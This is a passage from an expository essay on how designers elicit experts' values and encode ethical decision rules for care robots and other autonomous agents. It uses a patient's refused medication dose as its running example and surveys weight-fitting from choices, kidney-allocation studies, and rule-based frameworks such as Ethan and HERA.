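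The thesis also contains an accidental example of translation going wrong. One table recommends a small safety margin around obstacles in hospitals and a large one in care homes, but a later list of guidelines recommends the reverse.

The engineers were mostly silent when Landuyt presented ethical requirements as text, but began to debate the requirements after seeing a diagram of the whole design process as a repeating cycle. This is encouraging, but a member of the team made the observations informally and without a comparison group. Landuyt acknowledges that other researchers may find the result hard to reproduce.

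### Whose values count

A nurse can say how dangerous it is to miss a dose and how often patients change their minds an hour later, but her training doesn't settle how much weight the patient's decision should have against that danger. The patient, who has to live with the outcome, has at least as good a claim to answer that question. Designers can easily miss this difference when they ask experts for "the rule", because the answer mixes medical facts with a judgement about whose wishes should prevail.

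Different groups give different answers. In everyday corridor scenes, Landuyt's hospital participants preferred the standard planner because it was predictable, and often described the experimental one as erratic or inefficient. In elderly care, participants preferred the experimental planner. They saw stopping and waiting as a lack of reciprocity, and steering aside as attentiveness to residents who might not be able to move out of the way. Landuyt concluded that no single setting would suit both places. Part of the difference may be technical, since the experimental planner was worse at handling walls.

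It is also unclear how far these preferences were the residents' own. The 20 participants included seven care workers, three engineers and three managers, but only two user or support representatives, so the answers mostly reflect what staff thought would suit the people in their care.

Other methods narrow the range of people involved at different stages. Abbo's focus groups consisted of ethics experts. In Axies, thousands of members of the public supplied opinions, but a few researchers decided which values those opinions expressed. A patient's remark, "leave me alone", could be recorded under autonomy, privacy or distrust, depending on who read it.

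Townsend's team want a much wider group to take part, including users, carers, advocacy groups, lawyers, community leaders and members of the public. They argue that consultation makes the resulting rules legitimate, though it may not produce agreement and can uncover deeper disagreements. If people still disagree, the group should identify the conflict and adopt a policy for how to proceed. This seems right, but the legitimacy depends on who takes part and how much influence they have. For example, a workshop of ten staff members and one patient could decide that the robot should report every refusal.

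For the refused dose, one such policy would let each patient say in advance whether she wants the supervisor told, with an exception for serious harm. That would return much of the decision to her, though somebody else would still have to decide what counts as serious.

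## Estimating experts' values from their judgements on cases

Designers can also skip the general questions and ask only for decisions. They show a nurse pairs of options, record her choices, and look for weights on the duties that would predict those choices. She doesn't have to put numbers on her values, which people find hard. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Many said that weighing the patients' features came closest to describing how they decided, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much.

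### Fitting weights to choices

The usual method gives each option a score by multiplying every entry in its duty profile by the weight of that duty and adding the results. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model then turns two scores into a probability. If two options have strengths *p* and *q*, the chance that someone chooses the first is *p*/(*p* + *q*). If each strength is the exponential of the option's score, the formula for the refused dose becomes:

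P(notify) = 1/(1 + exp(−**w**·**d**))

Here **d** is the duty profile for notify minus the one for accept, which is (+1, +1, −2). The weights **w** are *h* for harm prevention, *b* for benefit and *a* for autonomy, so **w**·**d** = *h* + *b* − 2*a*. When that sum is zero, the probability is 0.5. Suppose a nurse gives extra weight to harm prevention and a doctor to autonomy.

| | Weights (*h*, *b*, *a*) | **w**·**d** | P(notify) |
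|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (2, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Doctor | (1, 1, 2) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Average of their weights | (1.5, 1, 1.5) | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The 0.73 is a prediction that the nurse would choose to notify about 73 times if somebody asked her the same question 100 times. It doesn't mean that notifying has a 73% chance of being right.

In practice the designer knows the choices but not the weights, so software searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. One case is not enough to determine them. If the nurse notifies 73% of the time, *h* + *b* − 2*a* is about 1, but the weights (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (3, 2, 2) all satisfy this. The designer needs cases with different trade-offs, such as some in which only harm and autonomy differ.

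The larger the weights are overall, the more consistently the person chooses. Doubling the nurse's weights to (4, 2, 2) leaves the proportions between her duties unchanged but raises her probability of notifying from 0.73 to 0.88.

### Averaging people who disagree

In the example, the nurse usually notifies and the doctor nearly always accepts the refusal, so no expert has a 0.38 chance of notifying. A robot that used the averaged weights and chose the more likely option would accept the refusal every time, and its weights would not show that the nurse objected.

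Averaging the weights also gives more influence to whoever answers more consistently. If the nurse's weights were (4, 2, 2), the average would be (2.5, 1.5, 2) and the probability would be 0.5, even though her priorities among the duties had not changed. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size fixes this, but the average still hides the disagreement. A designer could instead keep a separate model for each expert and take a vote among them. With one nurse and one doctor the vote would be tied, but the designer would at least see that they disagree.

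### Public choices about kidneys

The most detailed studies of this method concern kidney allocation. Vincent Conitzer, Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote all the kidney studies discussed here, so the findings are less independent than if separate research groups had produced them. The human participants were lay people.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) worked on exchanges in which patients swap willing but incompatible donors. An algorithm looks for the largest possible number of transplants. The researchers used the public's preferences only to choose among solutions that tied for the most transplants.

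They first asked 100 online workers which facts about a patient ought to count, and kept the three most popular categories: age, health-related behaviour and general health. From these they made up eight patients, each of whom was 30 or 70, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 workers chose one patient from each of the 28 pairs. They picked the otherwise healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94.0% of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission in 6.4% of theirs.

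The researchers turned these choices into scores and ran 20 simulations of five years of an exchange. The algorithm matched about 62% of patients with or without the scores, but when it used them, the most favoured type of patient got a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Evenly spaced scores in the same order gave almost the same matches, so the exact values hardly mattered.

That last result is only partly reassuring for the care robot, because it concerns the order of whole patients. The robot's designer is estimating weights on separate duties, and getting their order right may not be enough. For example, the weights (5, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 4) both rank harm prevention above autonomy and autonomy above benefit, but the robot would notify with the first set and accept with the second.

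Experts could answer the same kind of survey, but there is no reason to expect the same scores. Freedman and colleagues called their study a proof of concept and said that a real exchange would have to involve medical experts and other stakeholders. They also doubted that medical training helps much in judging how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

### Asking the same question again

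Most surveys of this kind ask each question once, which assumes that people would give the same answer next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this assumption by giving online participants 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice. After exclusions, the two studies had 19 and 52 participants, all lay people.

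In the larger study, individuals stuck to their answers more than 99% of the time on pairs that nearly everyone agreed about. On the three controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer 12 to 14% of the time (the abstract gives a range of 10 to 18% across both studies). Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to each of the six repeated pairs.

Haste doesn't seem to explain why people departed from their usual answers. On one controversial pair, they took an average of 13.7 seconds when they did so and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. People also wavered more when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that these were close calls for them. This is a problem for fitting weights, because close calls are the most informative about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

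Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since even the models of a simulated participant who followed fixed rules perfectly agreed on only about 89% of pairs. The rest suggests that people decided somewhat differently from day to day.

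The repeated answers can also show whether an even split comes from indecision or disagreement. On one pair, participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time overall, but individuals gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. Most of the split was therefore between people with fairly settled and opposite views.

Nurses' judgements might be more stable than these participants', because nurses have dealt with many refusals and know what followed. Or they might be less stable, because nurses can think of more considerations. Boerstler and colleagues say that doctors or kidney patients could show different amounts of instability. A designer can check by asking some of the questions again on another day.

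### Four sources of error

Poor predictions can come from noise, a real change of mind, missing features or the wrong form of model, and each needs a different remedy.

Suppose a nurse answers the refused-dose question ten times in two weeks, accepting the refusal five times and choosing to notify five times. If the two answers are mixed irregularly, the variation looks like noise, and collecting more answers will help to average it out. If she accepts the refusal in the first five sessions and notifies in the last five, she has probably changed her mind, and averaging would mix her old view with her current one. Boerstler's stability score is 50% in both situations, so a designer would need to look at the order of the answers and ask her about them.

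People can change their minds quickly once they start giving reasons. Four of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their view of whether some feature mattered. One had said that a patient's weekly working hours after the transplant shouldn't count, then began using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. In a survey that recorded only choices, this change would have looked like inconsistency.

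A missing feature can also look like noise. If the nurse accepts one refusal and reports another with the same duty profile, she may have done so because the second patient was confused. The software has no entry for confusion, so no set of weights can explain her answers, and asking her the same questions again will not help. Asking what else she wanted to know would help. Four of the interviewees volunteered that they needed more information to decide.

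A model of the wrong form fails even when the expert is perfectly consistent and the software has every fact she uses. Suppose the nurse ignores minor harm but treats serious harm as decisive. She accepts a refusal when notifying is one step better on harm and one step worse on autonomy, but she notifies when both differences are two steps. The first choice requires *h* to be smaller than *a*, and the second requires it to be larger. If the two cases come up equally often, the best-fitting weights predict that she notifies 60% of the time in the first case, where she never does, and 70% in the second, where she always does.

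Such reasoning is common. Half of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. For example, some counted whether a patient had dependants but ignored how many. For others, the importance of one feature depended on another, so that dependants mattered only if they were young. Some decided by the most important feature on which the patients clearly differed, without weighing it against the rest. All 20 were lay people, so the interviews don't show how often professionals reason in these ways. But nurses work with thresholds every day, such as a hospital rule that staff must report a missed dose when the danger exceeds a set level.

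Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) responded with a two-step model in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. It first learns how each person edits the individual features, then combines the edited features. For the nurse, an editing rule could turn a harm of −1 into 0 and leave −2 unchanged, after which ordinary weights would fit both her choices. The researchers report that their models were at least as accurate as earlier ones on kidney-allocation decisions. Editing rules can repair the form of the model, but they can't supply a fact that the description leaves out, such as the patient's confusion.

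### Choosing the next question

Experts' time is expensive, so designers want to learn the weights from as few questions as possible. In active learning, software uses the answers so far to choose the most informative next question, typically one whose answer it cannot yet predict. If the current estimate put *h* + *b* close to 2*a*, the case of the refused dose would be a good one to ask about.

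Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared active learning with asking random questions. They used simulated people, not human experts or lay participants, who answered up to 50 questions each, and deliberately broke the assumptions on which active learning relies. One version of active learning selects the pair closest to the current dividing line between the two answers. The other, a Bayesian version, keeps track of a range of plausible models and selects the question expected to narrow that range most.

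Both versions did better than random questions while the simulated person's weights stayed the same. After the weights changed, the Bayesian version usually overtook random questioning again when cases had five features, in some settings within ten questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both versions often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. The software had chosen its earlier questions to estimate weights that the person no longer had.

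Active learning also lost much of its advantage over random questions when the model had the wrong form. When the simulated person decided by if-then rules but the software fitted weights, active learning helped slightly with many features, and was no better or even worse than random questions with few. The advantage also shrank when the model left out features that the person used.

The Bayesian version still did better when the simulated people had fixed weights but sometimes misjudged the final comparison. Active learning had almost no advantage when their weights varied randomly from one question to the next.

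Nobody has established which of the simulated people nurses most resemble, so these results give only conditional predictions about experts. A cautious designer would start with some random and repeated questions, then switch to active learning if the nurse's answers were stable and the model fitted them reasonably well.

### What happens with doctors and ethicists

Doctors also disagree. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 US physicians 50 written dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. The researchers had tagged every recommendation as promoting, violating or being neutral towards each of four principles: autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They then fitted weights to the differences between the two recommendations' tags, using the same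 logistic formula as for the refused dose.

In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, neither recommendation had the support of more than 70% of the physicians. Their agreement was 0.244, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers designed the cases to be hard, so these results are little evidence of how much physicians disagree about everyday decisions. Each physician also answered each dilemma only once, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from individuals who would answer the same dilemma differently another time, as Boerstler's participants did.

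As a group, the physicians gave more weight to autonomy than to nonmaleficence or justice. Individually, only 11 of the 25 had weights that a statistical test could distinguish from equal weights on all four values. The other 14 may weigh the values about equally, or 50 answers may be too few to tell.

Physicians also disagreed about the tags. When eight of them tagged the cases again, pairs of physicians gave the same tag 59% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a value was involved, and few were about its direction. Because the tags supply **d** in the formula, these disagreements can change its predictions. If someone decided that the missed dose made no difference to benefit, **d** would change from (+1, +1, −2) to (+1, 0, −2). The nurse's predicted chance of notifying would then fall from 0.73 to 0.5 without any change in her values.

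Doctors also disagree about matters other than ethics. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses data from 186 physicians who judged whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. If two doctors chose differently about a refused dose, a designer would need to check whether they disagreed about autonomy or about the danger of missing the dose.

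Direct comparisons of experts with lay people are scarce. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, surveyed both groups about a robot that might deceive an older adult sorting pills or a child playing a game. Lay people's choices and the answers from most of the ethical theories both reflected caution about deception in the riskier pill-sorting task when the person was performing badly. This similarity doesn't show that ethicists and lay people would choose alike, because the lay people gave their own views while the ethicists applied theories such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics.

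Keswani and colleagues cite a study by Krütli and colleagues in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public differed significantly in the organ-allocation policies they preferred. Weights from a public survey are therefore a poor substitute for experts' weights, and even ethicists' weights may not represent nurses' values well.

A language model also can't replace a panel if the designer wants to know how much experts disagree. Chandak and colleagues asked each of 12 models about each dilemma ten times. On a typical case, 11 of the 12 gave the same answer every time, and the models' answers did not vary noticeably more on the cases that divided the physicians.

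### Are the estimates better than guesses?

One defence of the method is that designers have to get the weights from somewhere. Freedman and colleagues note that committees often set the weights in real kidney exchanges in an ad hoc and opaque way. The Delft project took its hospital robot's weights from earlier software. Even if weights are estimated only roughly from nurses' choices, other people can inspect those choices and test the weights on new cases.

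One could test whether the estimates are also more accurate by holding back some of the experts' judgements and checking whether the fitted weights predict them better than the designers' own weights do. None of these studies made that comparison, but two give some indication of the answer.

We can run a rough version of the test on Boerstler's data by treating one participant as the designer who guesses another's values. In the larger study, models of two different people agreed on about 73% of pairs, compared with about 80% for two models of the same person from different sessions. Asking the person therefore gained six or seven percentage points over using somebody else's values. The real gain may be larger, because the researchers fitted the models of different people to all their sessions but the models of the same person to single sessions. The measured gain is still modest, and the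 participants were lay people.

The physicians' judgements give the defence less support. If a designer had guessed equal weights, the data could not have ruled out that guess for 14 of the 25 physicians. But equal weights produce a tie in the case of the refused dose.

The defence is most convincing for clear cases, where people's answers are stable and small errors in the weights don't change the decision. But a designer could probably have guessed many of those answers. In close cases, a designer's guess is more likely to be wrong, but the estimate is also least reliable. Even then, the fitted weights can show who disagrees and about which duty. The gap between the nurse's 0.73 and the doctor's 0.12 is more useful to the hospital than the average of 0.38, because it shows that the staff need to settle a policy on refusals before anyone programs the robot.

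## Deciding by explicit rules

To reach a decision, the program needs a rule for combining a nurse's weights or a ward's priorities. The most familiar rule is the weighted sum. For the refused dose, it gives a tie when the weights are equal and can support either choice when they are unequal.

In a sum, many small advantages can outweigh one grave violation. A designer who wants a person's safety to always outweigh any amount of saved equipment can rank the duties instead. Other designs also represent what causes what, what the agent intends, and which exceptions apply.

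### Choosing the least serious violation

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and two colleagues, 2016) uses a ranking to make an agent choose the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by the same four researchers, describes an earlier prototype for unmanned aircraft. They wrote the prototype in Ethan, a language they developed for BDI agents, which are programs that store beliefs about the world, desires (their goals) and intentions (the goals they are currently pursuing).

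In normal operation, the agent follows plans that comply with the rules of the air. If no plan applies, or the one it tried fails, it requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate. The agent has a ranking of those concerns for the current phase of flight, with higher numbers for worse violations.

In one test scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway while a manned aircraft is crossing ahead.

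| Plan | Possible violations | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft, collision with runway lights | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft, collision with a person | 1, 3 |
| Continue | Collision with a manned aircraft | 4 |

The agent compares the worst violation of each plan and turns left. If it had counted violations instead, it would have gone straight, since that plan has only one. If two plans tie on their worst violation, the agent compares their next-worst violations. In another scenario, an aircraft low on fuel can land on an empty road (ranks 4 and 2) or in a field with power lines (4, 3, 2 and 1). The agent chooses the road because the field adds a violation of rank 3.

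Dennis and colleagues contrast this design with an "ethical governor" for military aircraft, which blocks any plan it classes as unethical. When the brakes have failed, every plan violates something, so a strict veto would leave the aircraft with no plan.

For the refused dose, suppose a ward ranks harm to the patient at 3, bypassing her decision at 2 and loss of benefit at 1. Accepting the refusal violates the concerns ranked 3 and 1, while notifying violates only the one ranked 2, so the robot notifies. If the ward swaps the top two ranks, the robot accepts the refusal. Neither ranking produces a tie.

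However, the agent considers only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly. If missing a vitamin tablet counts as harm at all, the robot reports every refusal to take one. The designer can fix this example by ranking serious harm above autonomy and minor harm below it, but then someone has to define serious harm. The agent also ignores how likely a violation is, so a possible collision gets the same label whether it is nearly certain or very unlikely.

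"Do not harm people" is also too vague for a program to apply. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. Dennis and colleagues therefore had designers translate each general concern into specific outcomes for each phase of flight. This works if the designers know all the contexts and the agent is in only one at a time. When contexts overlap, the ranking can have gaps. For example, a patient might be subject to both a ward's policy and a drug trial's policy, and neither policy would rank its second-ranked concern against the other's. The researchers left this problem for future work.

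Even a simple ranking is easy to write down wrongly. The code listing for the brake failure reverses the ranks given in the text, assigning 4 to damage to the agent's own aircraft and 1 to hitting the manned one. An agent that applied the stated rule to the listed numbers would continue into the manned aircraft. In the text, the agent turned left, so the listing is presumably a mistake.

### Testing an action against several principles

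A list of violations doesn't distinguish harm that an agent causes from harm that it merely fails to prevent, or a side effect from a means. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) built these distinctions into HERA, short for Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents. HERA takes a model of the situation and an ethical principle in the form of a logical formula, and works out whether a given action is permissible under that principle. Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, list the six parts of the model:

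- *A*, the actions, including refraining from action;
- *C*, the possible consequences;
- *F*, equations that determine when each consequence occurs;
- *I*, what the agent intends by each action;
- *u*, a number for how good or bad each action and consequence is;
- *W*, the options, in each of which the agent performs exactly one action.

The program uses a "but-for" test of causation. One thing causes another if both are true and the second would have been false had the first been reversed.

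In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) apply the utilitarian principle to whole plans. Let *u*(*s*) be the sum of the utilities of all facts true in state *s*. A plan that ends in state *s* is permissible if and only if *u*(*s*) ≥ *u*(*s*′) for every state *s*′ that the agent could have reached.

They illustrate it with two well-known dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man in front of it. If each survival counts +1 and each death −1, intervening scores 5 − 1 = 4 in both cases and doing nothing scores 1 − 5 = −4. The utilitarian principle therefore requires both diverting the trolley and pushing the man, although many people think the two cases are very different.

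The principle of double effect separates them. It concerns actions with both good and bad effects, and Lindner and colleagues give five conditions for such an action to be permissible. In HERA's terms, an action α must meet all of these:

1. The action itself is not bad: *u*(α) ≥ 0.
2. The agent intends at least one consequence *c* with *u*(*c*) > 0.
3. The agent intends no consequence *c* with *u*(*c*) < 0.
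4. No consequence *c* with *u*(*c*) < 0 causes a consequence that the agent intends.
5. The utilities of the consequences add up to more than 0.

Diverting the trolley meets all five conditions. The one man's death is not a means of saving the five people, because they would also survive if the side track were empty. Pushing the man off the footbridge fails condition 4, because it uses his body to stop the trolley. It also fails condition 1 in the researchers' model, which gives the act of pushing a utility of −1.

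The scores in the refused-dose table total −1 for both accepting and notifying. Both are permissible under the utilitarian principle because neither is worse than the other, but neither is permissible under double effect because both fail condition 5.

A designer might object that the table leaves out the purpose of notifying, which is that the supervisor can get the patient to take her medicine. Suppose notifying reliably has this result, and the designer adds +1 for the harm avoided and +1 for the benefit gained. Notifying now totals +1, which breaks the utilitarian tie. Whether it also passes double effect depends on how the patient is protected. If the supervisor persuades her to take the medicine, the robot's bypassing her was a side effect, and notifying is permissible. If the supervisor has the dose given against her will, overriding her decision is the means of protecting her, and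 notifying is impermissible. The robot would have to predict which the supervisor will do.

Lindner and Möllney describe a similar dependence on the modeller. Many textbooks say that deontology forbids diverting the trolley, but HERA's deontological principle depends only on the value of the act itself, and pulling a lever has a value of 0 in their model. To get the textbook answer, the modeller has to give the act a negative value. The modeller therefore makes part of the moral judgement when describing the situation, before the program applies any principle.

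In HERA, refraining never causes anything, so if the designer models accepting the refusal as doing nothing, the robot may accept it under a principle of doing no harm, however dangerous the missed dose is. Lindner and colleagues also define a stricter principle, after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which an agent must neither cause harm nor allow harm that it could avoid. No plan in either trolley problem satisfies this principle, and neither option for the refused dose does if both the missed dose and the bypassed decision count as harms.

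Reasonable utilities can also produce an absurd result. Dennis's slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, describe a smart home that would not evacuate its residents in a fire at night. Its utilities are −1 for having the lights on, −1 for people leaving the house and +10 for people being safe. The residents need light to get out, and they must leave to be safe. The good far outweighs the bad, but double effect forbids using bad consequences as a means to good ones, so it rules out the evacuation.

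People asked to approve these utilities one at a time might well have approved them all. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, argue more generally that eliciting values from stakeholders does not guarantee that a system is correct. One remedy in Dennis's slides is a context rule, which changes the utilities when a stated condition holds. During a fire, it could set the utilities of leaving and of the lights to 0. The evacuation would then go ahead, but only if whoever wrote the rules had anticipated fires.

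### Looking several steps ahead

Actions that look bad in isolation can have good results later. If the care robot waits ten minutes and offers the dose again, the delay does a little harm, but the patient may take the medicine willingly. Lindner and colleagues therefore judged whole plans instead of single actions.

Judging a whole plan can take much more computation than judging a single decision. To decide whether a plan causes harm, Lindner and colleagues check whether the agent could have avoided the harm by skipping some combination of its actions. A plan with 20 actions has 2²⁰ such combinations, or just over a million. For the utilitarian principle, the program must compare the plan's result with every state the agent could reach. A robot that chooses among five actions at each of ten steps has nearly ten million possible sequences. A good algorithm may not need to examine them one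 by one, but a method that works for a single decision may not work for an afternoon on a ward.

An agent written in Ethan avoids most of this work because it only compares a few plans, and the planner has already labelled their possible violations. The planner still has to predict those violations. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the plans and labels by hand for each scenario.

Predictions can also be wrong. Dennis and Slavkovik describe a robot that simulates its own actions and people's movements to check whether someone is about to come to harm. Researchers calculated the robot's chances of rescuing a person using a simplified model on a five-by-five grid. The results differed greatly from those of experiments with the robot, largely because its real surroundings were unlike the grid.

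### Deriving verdicts in a logic program

In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) wanted the program to derive moral judgements itself from a description of events. If a programmer instead labelled an action "intentional killing" and forbade anything with that label, the program would be applying a judgement the programmer had already made, and every new scenario would need new labels.

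They used the event calculus, a logic for working out which facts are true at each moment from the events that start and end them. Their framework has four parts. An action model simulates what happens after an action, and a causal model traces which events led to which. Neither contains any ethics. A model of the Good assigns values to the events, and a model of the Right uses the causal chain, and those values when necessary, to classify the action as permissible or impermissible. Designers can replace one part without changing the others.

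The rules about killing, for example, come to this:

- An action is impermissible if one of its consequences is a killing.
- An action is permissible if the program cannot show that it is impermissible.

An action is therefore permitted by default, but can become impermissible when the agent gets new information. If the care robot has a similar rule against causing harm, it is permitted to accept a refusal until it learns that missing this drug is dangerous.

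Berreby and colleagues tested the framework on a doctor choosing among three experimental treatments for groups of 100 patients. Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. Of the patients Gamma cures, 30 recover only because they receive organs from the 30 who died. If a cure counts as good, a death as bad and no change as neither, the program reaches these verdicts:

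| Principle | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst consequence must be the least bad | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Benefits must at least equal costs | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Act utilitarianism | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Rule utilitarianism | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| No killing | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
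| Double effect | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible |

Gamma saves the most people on balance, so it is the act utilitarian choice, but it violates the doctrine of double effect because some of the deaths are a means to the cures. Rule utilitarianism permits even Alpha, which kills more people than it cures, because all three treatments fall under a single rule about giving uncertain cures and their combined balance is positive (−5 + 5 + 20 = 20).

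The researchers then replaced the model of the Good with one based on respecting the right to life. Under this model, any event that involves people without violating that right counts as good, including leaving patients unchanged. The balance becomes 60 for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma, so act utilitarianism permits only Alpha. The facts and the utilitarian rule stayed the same. The verdict changed only because the new model counts it as good that Alpha leaves 65 patients as ill as before.

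Translating a philosophical principle into a few clauses can also change it a great deal. The framework's version of Kant's rule against using people merely as means makes an action impermissible if it causes any event that involves people and isn't the action's aim. Since leaving someone unchanged counts as such an event, a harmless treatment that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged would be impermissible, which Kant's rule hardly requires. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is only one of many possible translations.

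Permitting actions by default is risky because the program treats an action as harmless when it has no information about possible harm. If the drug database has no entry for a medicine, the robot can't derive any harm from missing a dose, so the program permits it to accept the refusal. Prohibiting actions by default would be safer here, but a robot that needed proof of harmlessness before every action could hardly move around a ward.

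A spelling mistake can have the same effect as a missing fact. In the printed program, the double-effect rule checks for a verdict labeled "benefitsCosts", but the rule that produces the verdict labels it "benCosts". If the program ran as printed, the check for a positive overall balance would never find a match, and Alpha would pass double effect. Alpha fails in the published results, so the working program presumably used matching labels. Lindner and Möllney's paper similarly prints the inequality that defines a bad consequence the wrong way round. Readers can at least find such mistakes in explicit rules, which would be much harder with a trained neural network.

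The framework also does not produce a decision when every option is impermissible. The ban on killing, for example, rules out all three treatments. The same would happen with the refused dose if the robot had one strict rule against causing harm and another against overriding patients. Berreby and colleagues only assessed actions and left open what the agent should do with the results. They also limited each simulation to a single action and represented intention only indirectly, by treating anything that serves as a means as intended.

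### Priorities, exceptions and referral

When two rules conflict, the usual solution is to give one priority. *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties* separates an agent's moral rules, which are often incompatible, from an ethical rule that ranks them. Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI*, proposed a general framework to replace the one-off extensions researchers had been writing for BDI agents. Dennis's slides include a diagram of the framework in which separate modules assess safety, privacy, dignity and politeness, and an arbiter combines their reports.

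A priority order doesn't always give priority to the most important rule. Broersen (2020), in *How to make the BOID ethical*, describes an agent design that always applies the highest-priority rule among those that currently apply. Suppose a care robot has three rules, from most to least important:

1. If the record shows a missed dose, notify the supervisor.
2. If a patient refuses a dose, do not contact the supervisor.
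3. If a patient refuses a dose, record it as missed.

When the patient refuses, the record doesn't yet show a missed dose, so the robot begins with rule 2 and concludes that it should not contact the supervisor. Then it records the missed dose. Rule 1 would now apply, but it contradicts a conclusion the robot has already reached, so the robot never notifies anyone. A designer who had checked only that the notification rule came first would not have expected this.

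*Understanding the Role of Moral Principles in Business Ethics* summarises the philosopher John McDowell's view that any system of moral principles is a misguided attempt to codify moral judgement. He follows Aristotle in holding that such principles are true only "for the most part". Default rules partly answer this objection because they allow for exceptions. But someone still has to think of each exception, and McDowell thinks people with good moral judgement recognise exceptions nobody has listed.

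More recent work builds on the SLEEC rules that Townsend's team developed and concentrates on making exceptions easier to write and check. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) applies formal methods to such rules for autonomous agents. *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems* (Scandurra, De Sanctis and Filippone) turns SLEEC rules into a model that a machine can run directly once software has checked it for conflicting and redundant rules.

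The basic form of a rule is "when, then, unless". For example, when the patient refuses a dose, then the robot accepts the refusal, unless missing the dose would cause serious harm. Scandurra and colleagues add response delays and an "unless, until" clause that suspends a rule temporarily. The robot could then wait ten minutes before responding, or suspend the rule for a confused patient until a nurse has assessed her. This is better than a permanent exception, because the patient's refusal counts again once her confusion has passed.

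If the rules don't settle a case, the agent can refer it to a person. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel gave this as one reason to equip a robot with several principles. When the principles give conflicting verdicts, the robot can signal its uncertainty, hesitate and ask people what they think is right. The researchers also suggested that a plan acceptable under several principles may be acceptable to more people.

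Disagreement between principles is a useful warning sign, but it can't reveal an error in the description of the situation that they all rely on. If the drug record wrongly lists the missed dose as harmless, the utilitarian principle, double effect and the ban on causing harm may all permit accepting the refusal, leaving the robot with no warning. Some agents also have no time to ask, such as the aircraft with failed brakes, which has to turn before anyone could answer.

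Referring a hard case to a supervisor can also decide it. When the patient refuses a dose, asking the supervisor what to do tells her about the refusal, so a robot that refers every hard case has already overridden the patient's wish to keep the refusal private. The robot could first ask the patient whether it may tell someone, and contact the supervisor without the patient's consent only if the danger is serious.

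## Deciding by comparison with earlier cases

Ward staff may disagree on a rule for refused medication but still agree about particular refusals. A case-based agent can work from such judgements, so nobody has to write a rule with all its exceptions beforehand. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Case Repositories* that theologians and lawyers of the 14th to 17th centuries called reasoning from cases casuistry, and that some modern scholars rejected it as open to manipulation. American courts reason in a similar way when they follow precedent.

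### From a stored case to a decision

A stored case describes a situation, the decision somebody made, and often the reasons. When a new situation comes up, the program retrieves similar cases and compares them with it to make a decision or advise a person. It then stores the outcome as another case. According to *CBR in Context*, this is how a case-based reasoner learns to repeat earlier successes and avoid earlier failures.

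The comparison is the difficult step. Suppose experts have already judged two refusals, and the robot stores each as the differences between notifying and accepting in harm prevention, benefit and autonomy, in that order. The experts chose to notify in the case stored as (+1, 0, −2) and to accept in the one stored as (0, +1, −2). The refused dose is (+1, +1, −2), one step away from each, so a robot that copied the most similar case would have another tie.

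### Truth-Teller

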